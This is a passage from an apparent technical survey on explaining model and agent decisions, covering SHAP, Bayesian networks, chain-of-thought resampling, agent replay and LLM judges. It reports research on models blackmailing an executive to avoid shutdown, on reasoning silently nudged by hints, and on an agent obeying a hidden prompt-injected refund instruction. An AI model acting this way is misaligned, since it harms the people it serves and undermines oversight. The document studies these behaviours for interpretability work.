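Exact scores are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and collections of trees, because the averages are easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing exact scores is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks built from the same S-shaped function. Nobody knows an efficient method for this group of counting problems, and most experts doubt that one exists.

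Dependence between clues makes SHAP scores harder to compute. In a naive Bayes model, one cause, such as an outage, produces several clues that are independent of one another once the cause is given. Computing the probability of an outage from any set of clues takes one multiplication per clue. But deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard under this model, even for a program that only returns one of its inputs, because SHAP averages probabilities over exponentially many sets of clues. Scores in log-odds need no averaging, because each clue adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio regardless of which clues came before it.

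These theorems concern exact scores in the worst case. Approximate scores take much less computation, provided the engineer can compute the payoff of any one coalition. When payoffs are probabilities, a clue can change them by at most 1 in either direction, so an average over 400 random orders has a standard error of at most 0.05, regardless of the number of clues. Sampling needs much more computation to determine whether a score lies just above or just below a threshold. It also cannot correct a wrong payoff, and for conditional removal the engineer usually has to estimate the payoff from limited data.

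### Scoring what makes a forecast uncertain

Suppose a program forecasts a flight's delay, $Y$. One input, $X$, sets the expected delay, and another, $Z$, sets the spread around it. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this form, with $Y \sim \mathcal{N}(X, Z^2)$ and both inputs drawn independently between 0 and 1. If Shapley values are computed for the expected value of $Y$, $X$ gets all the credit and $Z$ scores zero, although a passenger with a connecting flight may care more about $Z$.

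Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff. One option is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty question and 0 for a settled one, and doubling $Z$ adds exactly 1 bit to the forecast. With negative entropy as the payoff, the scores add up to the total reduction in uncertainty that the inputs brought about. Another option scores each coalition by how close its forecast comes to the final one, using a measure called KL divergence:

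$$v_{KL}(S) = -D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$$

These scores add up to the divergence between the final forecast and the forecast made with no inputs.

For the failed payment, each payoff gives a different explanation of the same 10%:

| Payoff | Payment failed | Bank down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the card has expired | +0.213 | −0.213 |
| Log-odds | +1.15 | −1.15 |
| Uncertainty about the card, in bits | +0.26 | −0.26 |
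| Closeness to the final belief, in bits | −0.30 | +0.30 |

By the last measure the failure scores negatively, because on its own it moves the estimate away from the final answer.

Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) point out in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* that scoring a clue by the divergence between the forecasts before and after it arrives can mislead, because a divergence is never negative. The failure moves the belief from 10% to 53% and the outage moves it back, so both would get positive scores even though the belief ends where it began. Utkin and colleagues instead measure how much closer each clue brings the forecast to the final one, so the contributions still add up. When limited training data leave the class probabilities uncertain, their method reports a range for each score.

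Entropy can still miss how firmly a program holds its belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from the weight of evidence behind it, using an ideal observer whose estimate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha_0 + n\pi + m\kappa}{w_0 + n + m}$$

Here $\alpha_0/w_0$ is the starting estimate and $w_0$ its weight. There are $n$ earlier cases, of which a share $\pi$ were failures, and $m$ new cases, of which a share $\kappa$ were failures. If $\alpha_0 = 1$, $w_0 = 2$ and half of the earlier payments through a bank failed, the estimate is 50% whether the record covers 2 payments or 200. Ten new failures in a row raise it to 86% with the short record and 52% with the long one. Before those failures, the entropy of the next payment is 1 bit with either record, and the record's score is zero because the starting estimate was also 50%.

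To detect the difference, we have to separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty that more data could remove. Watson and colleagues do this with several models trained for the same task. They take the entropy of the average forecast and subtract the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If two models both forecast 50%, the result is zero, and the full 1 bit of entropy counts as uncertainty about the world. If one forecasts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but 0.53 of the 1 bit comes from their disagreement. An engineer can use this part as the payoff to find out which inputs contribute to the disagreement.

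### Putting error bars on the explanation

The scores themselves are estimates, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach error bars to them. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, fit the same kind of weighted linear model as LIME and Kernel SHAP, but treat the coefficients as unknown quantities with a probability distribution:

$$y = \phi^{T} z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi_x(z)\big)$$

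Here $y$ is the system's output for an altered input $z$, $\phi$ holds the scores, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the usual LIME or SHAP weight. The fit gives a range for each score, called a credible interval, and an estimate of how far the linear model is from the outputs.

Slack and colleagues tested the ranges by computing 95% intervals from 100 altered inputs and checking how often they contained the scores computed from 10,000. On two tables of personal data and two collections of images, BayesLIME's intervals contained those scores 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. Ordinary LIME could rank a different feature first with 100 altered inputs than with 2,000, and its output didn't show that 100 were too few.

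The intervals also help an engineer plan. To estimate every score to within $W$ on either side at 95% confidence, the number of further altered inputs needed after the first $S$ is about

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ measures the error of the fit so far and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. With $s^2 = 0.05$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $S = 200$, a precision of ±0.05 takes about 415 more, and ±0.025 takes about 2,260. In tests on handwritten digits, some images needed 200 and others as many as 20,000.

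An explanation can have a narrow interval and still be poor, because adding altered inputs shrinks the uncertainty about the scores towards zero but does not remove the misfit of the straight line. In the payment case, BayesSHAP would converge to +0.213 and −0.213 with unlimited data. The line based on those scores gives a chance of 31% after a failure, when the program gives 53%. For an outage alone, it gives −11%, which is impossible for a probability. An engineer who sees a narrow interval and a large error term should suspect an interaction.

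If the system's output is random, the error term includes that randomness as well as the straight line's misfit. Running the same altered input several times separates the two, because only the randomness varies between runs.

### Explanations made for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. The payment case is a small one, with arrows from the card and the bank to the payment. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) organises the explanation methods designed for such models. Several of these methods handle explaining away better than single scores do.

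One method reports the most probable complete story. After a failed payment, "card expired, bank up" and "card valid, bank down" each have a 47% chance, and both problems together have a 5% chance. Once the outage is known, "card valid" is the most probable, at 90%. Complete stories become unwieldy in larger networks. Derks and de Waal use a medical network with eight variables, including smoking, bronchitis, lung cancer and a recent trip to Asia. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable story covers everything, even the trip and the X-ray result.

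Another method, the most relevant explanation, keeps only the variables that help explain the evidence. It selects the partial story with the largest generalised Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the story is true divided by its probability if the story is false. In the medical network, bronchitis alone has the largest factor, 6.14, while smoking has only 1.73. For the failed payment, an expired card and an outage each have a factor of 10, and the two together have 5.5, so the method selects a single cause. If the outage becomes part of the evidence, the factor for an expired card falls to exactly 1, which means the card then explains nothing. The score of −0.213 for the outage did not show this.

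An agent usually has to act on a belief, and the same-decision probability is the chance that it would act the same way after seeing more evidence. Suppose the booking agent asks the customer for a new card whenever the chance that the current one has expired exceeds 50%. After a failed payment, that chance is 52.6%, so the agent asks. If it checked the bank first, there is a 47.4% chance that it would find the bank working and still ask, and a 52.6% chance that it would find an outage and not ask. The same-decision probability is therefore 47.4%, and the agent should check the bank before bothering the customer.

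Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, look for a small set of features that is enough to make the same decision very likely. This relaxes the logical guarantee that Huang and Marques-Silva wanted for refund decisions. In the payment case, the final decision is not to ask for a new card. If only the failure is known, there is a 52.6% chance that the program would reach that decision once it had the other clue. If only the outage is known, the program would always reach it, so "the bank is down" is a sufficient explanation. Same-decision probabilities are hard to compute in general, so Wang and colleagues maximise the expected prediction instead, which is tractable for several kinds of model and guarantees a minimum same-decision probability.

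### How language models update probabilities

All of these methods need a network that somebody has written down, and a language model does not come with one. Explaining the model's probabilities as Bayesian beliefs also requires that they behave like Bayesian beliefs.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests this by comparing two quantities for pairs of hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$. One is the update that the model's own likelihoods call for, and the other is the change in log-odds that takes place:

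$$\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \quad \text{and} \quad \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that it rises steadily with size among pretrained models from five families, and that its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters is 0.906. This is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect coefficient.

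Language models do worse on stricter tests. A Bayesian's current belief should equal the average of its possible updated beliefs, weighted by their chances, which is called the martingale property. For example, after a failed payment, the agent believes with probability 0.526 that the card has expired. It has a 0.474 chance of finding the bank up, which would raise that probability to 1, and a 0.526 chance of finding it down, which would lower it to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.526, the same as the current belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments with synthetic data in which modern language models violated this property. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt.

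A model's stated probability may also differ from its internal belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, early in games with hidden information, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. Updating followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on. Scores for a stated number may therefore describe how the model reports its belief more than how it formed that belief.

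Many language models are good at explaining away. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on 11 questions about two causes of one effect, which 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. It measured how much the probability of one cause falls when the other is present rather than absent. The students' answers fell by only about 0.1, and most models' fell by more. In the payment case the right figure would be 0.9, but the experiment had no single right answer because it gave no exact probabilities. Adding irrelevant text to the prompts made many models explain away less, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored the effect. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier study of four models, had found no explaining away in GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, so the ability varies with the model.

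Dettki and colleagues then fitted a small Bayesian network to each model's answers:

$$P(\text{no effect}) = (1-m_1 C_1)\,(1-m_2 C_2)\,(1-b)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the chances that each cause, when present, produces the effect, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned does. The payment case has $m_1 = m_2 = 1$ and $b = 0$. If 5% of payments also failed for unmentioned reasons, the chance that the card had expired, given a failure with the bank up, would be 69%, not 100%. Most of the models gave less weight to unmentioned causes than the students did. This may be partly because the prompts did not specify whether other causes were possible.

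Such a network can serve as an explanation. Like LIME, it approximates the model's answers with something simpler, but it can represent explaining away, and an engineer can apply the methods for Bayesian networks to it. Dettki and colleagues tested whether it predicts answers it was not fitted to, by leaving out one of the 11 questions at a time. The predictions were better when the models reasoned step by step, particularly when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Good predictions do not show that the model computes its answers as the network does, and the experiment covered only one causal structure.

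Developers can also do the updating outside the model. Filbry and colleagues conclude that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates. In one method from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical a new observation would be if an event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. Ordinary software turns the ratings into likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule. This records how much each observation changed the log-odds, so an engineer does not have to estimate it by deleting observations, although the ratings still come from a black box.

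Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the wrong probability if dependent evidence is treated as independent. Suppose two agents report that a card has expired, each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the second agent copied the first. Multiplying both ratios raises the chance from 10% to 74%, but the evidence supports only 36%. The forecasting method addresses this by showing the model the earlier observations when it rates a new one. Given the first report, a copy is equally typical whether or not the card has expired, so its ratio should be 1.

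## Explaining a chain of reasoning steps and tool calls

An agent's run consists of many calls to a language model. An engineer could score each call with the methods described so far, but even if all the scores were correct, together they would not explain the run.

### Why scores for single steps do not combine

Suppose the booking agent starts each case by writing one of two plans. Plan 1 is to read the insurance policy, and it leads to a refund 95% of the time. Plan 2 is to check only the fare rules, and it leads to a refund 5% of the time. The agent picks plan 1 in 50% of runs if the request lacks the word "insurance" and in 60% if it contains the word. The last call follows the plan and ignores the wording of the request. The word then has three different scores:

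| Question | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the word change the choice of plan? | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| How much does it change the chance of a refund, end to end? | 0.59 − 0.50 | 0.09 |
| How much does it change the last call, with plan 1 already written? | 0.95 − 0.95 | 0 |

Adding the scores of the two calls gives 0.10, which is not the word's effect on the refund. The correct calculation multiplies the change in each plan's probability by that plan's chance of a refund, then adds the results:

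$$\sum_k \Delta P(\text{plan } k)\,P(\text{refund} \mid \text{plan } k) = 0.1 \times 0.95 - 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.09$$

This requires knowing the chance of a refund under plan 2, which the trace of a run that took plan 1 doesn't show. Running SHAP on every call doesn't show it either. SHAP's scores for the first call add up to a change in the chance of plan 1, while its scores for the last call add up to a change in the chance of a refund.

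A customer may want to know whether the word affected the plan in their own run. Suppose their run took plan 1, and that the word never switches the agent from plan 1 to plan 2. Of every 60 runs that take plan 1 with the word present, 50 would have taken it without the word. The word changed the plan in the other 10, or one in six, and the trace doesn't show whether the customer's run was one of those.

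### Cutting a run and generating the rest again

Resampling gives each step a score that does combine with the others. Let $V_t$ be the chance of a refund when the software keeps the first $t$ steps of a run and generates the rest afresh. With the word in the request, $V_0$ is 0.59. It rises to 0.95 once the agent has written plan 1, and to 1 when the agent issues the refund. The plan therefore scores 0.36 and the last call 0.05. These add up to 0.41, the gap between the actual outcome and the chance of it at the start, because the terms in between cancel:

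$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

SHAP's efficiency property has the same form, but here the steps are added in one fixed order instead of every possible order. A fixed order suits a run because a later step cannot cause an earlier one. The word "insurance" gets no score because it is present from the start.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to the sentences of a chain of thought. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They then compared the final answers:

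$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer when the model replaces it. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning, because replacing the sentence with a paraphrase does little to test what happens without it. If the airline's team refuses in 95% of runs with a certain sentence and in 70% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.32.

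An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when importance was measured by resampling. The two results are compatible because a calculation can supply the number that the answer depends on, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do that calculation whichever words it samples next.

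The study covered 20 chains of thought by one model with 14 billion parameters, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Resampling needs such problems because every sentence scores zero if all continuations end the same way. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the later sentences changed. The two methods' scores were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects.

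The average reasoning text in this study has 144 sentences, which requires 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects to generating so many continuations. It introduces AttriCoT, a method that estimates how earlier parts of a text affected the specific later sentences the model wrote.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It also grows when probability moves between two answers of no interest. They instead score a step by $V_t - V_{t-1}$, called its advantage in reinforcement learning. The outcome can be a correct answer or, if the aim is to explain what the model did, the same answer as in the original run.

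They used 50 continuations per step, so the difference between two neighbouring estimates can have a standard error of 0.1, as large as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. They therefore looked for lasting jumps in the whole series of estimates and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of a small model's steps qualified.

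Important steps can look ordinary. In one geometry problem, a model checked its work for mistakes twice. The first check did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second found a sign error in one coordinate, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

A step that scores zero didn't change what was going to happen, but the run may still have needed it. Suppose a strong model always evaluates a long logical expression correctly. Every intermediate result is necessary, but each one scores zero because the model would produce it again in any continuation.

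### Sentences that come back

A model may also repeat an idea a few lines after it was removed from the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to handle this, developed while studying a well-known test of misbehaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that the company will shut it down that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally conclude that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

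Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Whenever a removed idea reappeared, they cut the text there and resampled again. The number of interventions needed to keep the idea out is its resilience. They then used only the continuations in which the idea stayed out to the end:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

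Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points in a two-way decision near fifty-fifty. If the decision were a coin toss with 100 continuations on each side, sampling noise alone would give a sentence with no effect an average importance of about 0.01, so these scores show no detectable effect.

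Sentences that planned the threat scored higher. This probably follows partly from the definition, because a chain of thought that never mentions threatening the executive can hardly end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more informative because the definition doesn't imply it. Under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence scored about the same.

The experiment tested written sentences about self-preservation, not unwritten motives. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves. But the result does undermine the inference that a model's stated reason caused its action. The airline's engineer should therefore not assume that the rule checker's sentence about the passenger's own health caused the refusal until resampling shows that refusals become rarer without it.

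### Edited text and resampled text

It would take less compute to edit the reasoning by hand and see what changes. Macar and colleagues tried this by inserting sentences that might deter blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. The inserted sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, whether they were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model in another context. When the researchers instead sampled from the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail stopped completely.

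The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion, where the model changed its plan after 67% of resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of edited ones. It ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and about a quarter of the edited ones. The contrast in final outcomes suggests that models often react to an edit and later return to their original plan.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, saw models do this. They interfered with the reasoning of nine models on problems that all nine could solve. Given a false mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated argument, most models noticed and still reached the right answer. One model that came across a passage about the American Civil War remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

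Paraphrasing did more consistent damage than the false facts, although it preserved the content. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt about what came before, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter reasoning and more wrong answers. Comparing paraphrasing with the other edits is slightly unfair because the paraphrase covered the whole text up to that point, while the other edits changed only the latest step.

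Both results make hand edits hard to interpret. If an engineer replaces a step with a false statement and the answer stays the same, the step may have been unimportant, or the model may have corrected the error later. If rewording a step changes the answer, the cause may be the tone. Resampling the step from the same model avoids the unnatural text that hand edits introduce, so it is usually the better removal rule for reasoning steps.

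### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

Resampling can also trace an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence each time to measure how much of the hint's effect came through the written reasoning.

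The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text, with no single sentence responsible. With a hint, the model recalled slightly different facts, framed them differently and reconsidered less often, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. A reader who searches for one dishonest sentence may therefore not find any.

Du and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They asked a small model about ethical dilemmas, with or without a cue that favoured one verdict. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue but in only 15% with it, because the cued model was almost certain of its answer before it started to reason.

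Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could affect every continuation, while Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so it could affect the continuation only through the reasoning already written. The cue was also stronger than the hint. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it, whereas hints like the professor's usually fail to change the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a hint decided the outcome should keep it in the prompt and compare the result with a run that never had it. Removing the hint partway through shows how much of its influence the written reasoning already carried.

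Resampling many texts, with little compute spent on each, can also reveal hidden influences. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates who had the same résumé but different names. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and resampled once from every sentence. They then averaged the change in $p(\text{yes})$ from before a sentence to after it, across sentences with similar meanings. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. Comparing Black women with White men, they estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the name's effect came from differences in which sentences appeared. That estimate comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the resampled effects, and the link was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés.

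Some influences on a model's answer may not act through the meaning of the sentences in its reasoning. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, told two models that the writer of an ethical dilemma was in the wrong. One model's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% and the other's from 72.3% to 62.5%. The researchers found that the models openly acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses from the first model and 113 of 500 from the second.

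They then held each response fixed and compared the probability of every next token with and without the suggestion. Much of the influence passed through the model's internal numbers at the question itself and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks. Scoring sentences would not locate this influence, and finding it requires access to the model's internals.

### Replaying tool calls

Resampling also works for tool calls if the engineer can restore everything the agent could see. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer whose message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, pays it and then sends the customer a polite message. The harm happens in the third step, but the agent decided to pay the refund in the second. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) draws on several earlier studies to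 make the same general point that a failure can become visible at a different step from the one that did most to determine it.

Shah's software can sample an action again, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a given step onwards. In each case it runs the agent forward many times and reports how the outcomes shift. The demonstrations use simulated tools, but with real tools each replay could pay the customer again.

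Redrawing a step causes a problem because it also redraws every random step after it. Suppose the booking agent writes a greeting before it picks a plan, and the greeting affects nothing. The request contained the word "insurance", and the run took plan 1 and ended in a refund.

| Step | Chance of a refund if the run restarts here | Shift from the actual outcome | What the step itself added |
|---|---|---|---|
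| Greeting | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Plan | 0.59 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Last call | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The greeting matters as much as the plan when judged by the shift. Mahale (2026) proves in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that, for a small chain of steps, this happens on every run, so more continuations would not help. The last column avoids the problem by subtracting each step's shift from the next step's, which gives the advantage again.

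Shah solves this by picking the latest step whose shift is distinguishable from zero, reasoning that the outcome was settled after that. In this example, the step picked depends on how many continuations the engineer runs. With 20 per step, the shift of 0.05 at the last call would nearly always be too small to detect, so the rule would pick the plan. With 200, the rule would nearly always pick the last call.

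Mahale instead reuses the original random draws for all later steps, so those steps change only if their inputs do. The greeting then scores exactly zero. In Mahale's own test chain, this method and Shah's rule identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale does not call either one wrong. Shah's rule is meant to find the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's method is meant to find the step whose action changed the outcome.

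Reusing random draws can also miss a decisive step. In Mahale's chain, the decisive step scores exactly zero on about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. Redrawing fails for another reason when an agent always does the same thing in a given situation. If the booking agent refuses every time it reads that the condition is not met, redrawing its reply produces another refusal and a score of zero. The engineer then has to force a different action to learn anything about that step.

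Sometimes a failure occurs only when two steps go wrong together. Suppose a wrong refund requires the agent both to obey the hidden instruction and to skip the eligibility check. If the engineer redraws one mistake and keeps the other, the redrawn step looks fully responsible, whichever it is. Neither step seems to matter much if both are open to redrawing. Shah therefore computes Shapley values with steps as the players, where a coalition is the set of steps that keep their original actions. In a simulation with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, the scores were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, close to the theoretical value of 0.91. The test shows that the calculation works on a known structure, though real agents are more complicated.

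A single replay is weak evidence of what caused an agent's result. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, restarts the agent from that point, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That inference is safe only if the agent always makes the same choices when it reads the same text. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a programming agent that read a test file, found the right setting and fixed the bug. In one replay the agent opened the documentation instead and failed, which gave the first choice a score of 1. The paper warns that one such pair does not establish a cause. Suppose the agent succeeded 80% of the time after reading the test file and 60% after reading the documentation. The correct difference would be 0.2, but a single pair would give 1 in 32% of cases, 0 in 56% and −1 in 12%.

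### Checking a trace against a list of rules

Many engineers have only the trace and cannot restart the agent. They can still check the trace for mistakes by reading it themselves or having a language model do it. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this approach with LIME and SHAP.

The first experiment used a classifier that decides whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. Slightly altering the advertisements left the ranking of important words much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network. This correlation measures stability, not faithfulness, because a tool that always returned the same list would score 1.

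The agent tests covered 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each trace and noted whether the agent had broken any of six rules. One rule, on state tracking, required the agent to keep an accurate picture of the case as it worked. An agent breaks this rule if, for example, it changes a reservation and then continues to work from the old details. GPT-5 was not told whether the task had succeeded.

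On the airline tasks, state-tracking errors appeared in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. A link between these errors and failure is plausible and gives an engineer something specific to check, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

Chaduvula and colleagues list 28 successes and 22 failures, but their percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures. 52.6% is 10 out of 19, 19.4% is 6 out of 31, and the rates for the other five rules imply the same split. If those counts are right, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.027 that an association this strong would arise by chance. The usual correction for testing six rules raises this to 0.16. State tracking may well matter, but these 50 runs are not convincing evidence that it does.

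The web tasks provide even less evidence. The judge found a badly chosen tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as a hard blocker, but if the 15 mistakes had been distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would still have been a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

The study also includes a SHAP analysis of the airline runs. Chaduvula and colleagues represented each run as six yes-or-no labels from GPT-5, fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the labels, and ran SHAP on the regression. The SHAP scores describe how the regression uses the labels. They are easy to misread as an explanation of the agent, but the analysis did not use the agent's inputs or alter any of its steps.

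For a linear model, those scores contain little beyond the coefficients. In log-odds, the SHAP score of label $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a label that applies to a share $p$ of runs, the average size of the score is

$$|\beta_j| \times 2p(1-p)$$

so a label that applies to half the runs gets the largest boost. Breaking the rule on following the user's intent came first with 0.473, and state tracking second with 0.422. If the averages cover all 50 runs, the coefficients behind them are about 0.95 and 0.97, so the order reverses once the boost is gone. Errors in using tools came third with 0.415, yet runs with such errors succeeded more often than runs without them. The average size of a score hides that difference in direction.

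Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP can summarise many runs but cannot locate the mistake in one. They are probably right, but their experiment could not have shown otherwise, because the six labels omit the order of events. The experiment also doesn't show that the judge locates mistakes correctly, since they leave the comparison with human labels for future work. They never rerun an agent with a mistake corrected, so they cannot rule out that difficult tasks produce both tracking errors and failures without one causing the other.

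### What model judges miss

Measuring how often a judge is right requires traces with known mistakes. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with a script that handles every refund correctly, then inserted one mistake at a time. This produced 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. Four of the six kinds of mistake, such as paying a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, left the final reply unchanged.

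A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those hidden mistakes, depending on the kind. It could not have detected any of them, because the reply was identical to the one in the correct run. It also flagged many correct runs. Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracts the share of matching correct runs it flags, which gives zero for the hidden mistakes.

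The same model did far better when it received every step with an instruction to check each one, catching all the hidden mistakes and flagging none of the 100 correct runs. Traces therefore contain evidence that outcomes lack, and a judge can use it. The instruction also mattered, since the judge's score on the hidden mistakes fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when it received every step but had to assess only the reply.

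Even the careful judge hardly checked whether the reply was true. In some runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise at the end, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the four invented promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three readings did not measurably improve the results, because the readings mostly missed the same things. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its detection rate was high but it could not tell good runs from bad ones.

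Real mistakes were also harder to catch than inserted ones. When a language model ran the desk for 60 cases, simple rules could detect a fault in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted. These figures come from one medium-sized model, and stronger judges may do better.

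Finding a broken rule is also easier than finding the step that decided the outcome. Du and colleagues asked language models to predict from the text alone which reasoning steps were consequential. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on reasoning that ended in a right one. Consequential steps may be easier to predict when the answer is wrong, partly because the decisive step is then often the last line, where the model states an answer that the earlier steps had not led to.

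Replay can test such a diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave 13 leading models the traces of 62 failed runs in a simulated shop's back office. Each model had to pick one step and propose one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also restarted the agent five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a model gets no credit for a run in which the agent would have succeeded anyway.

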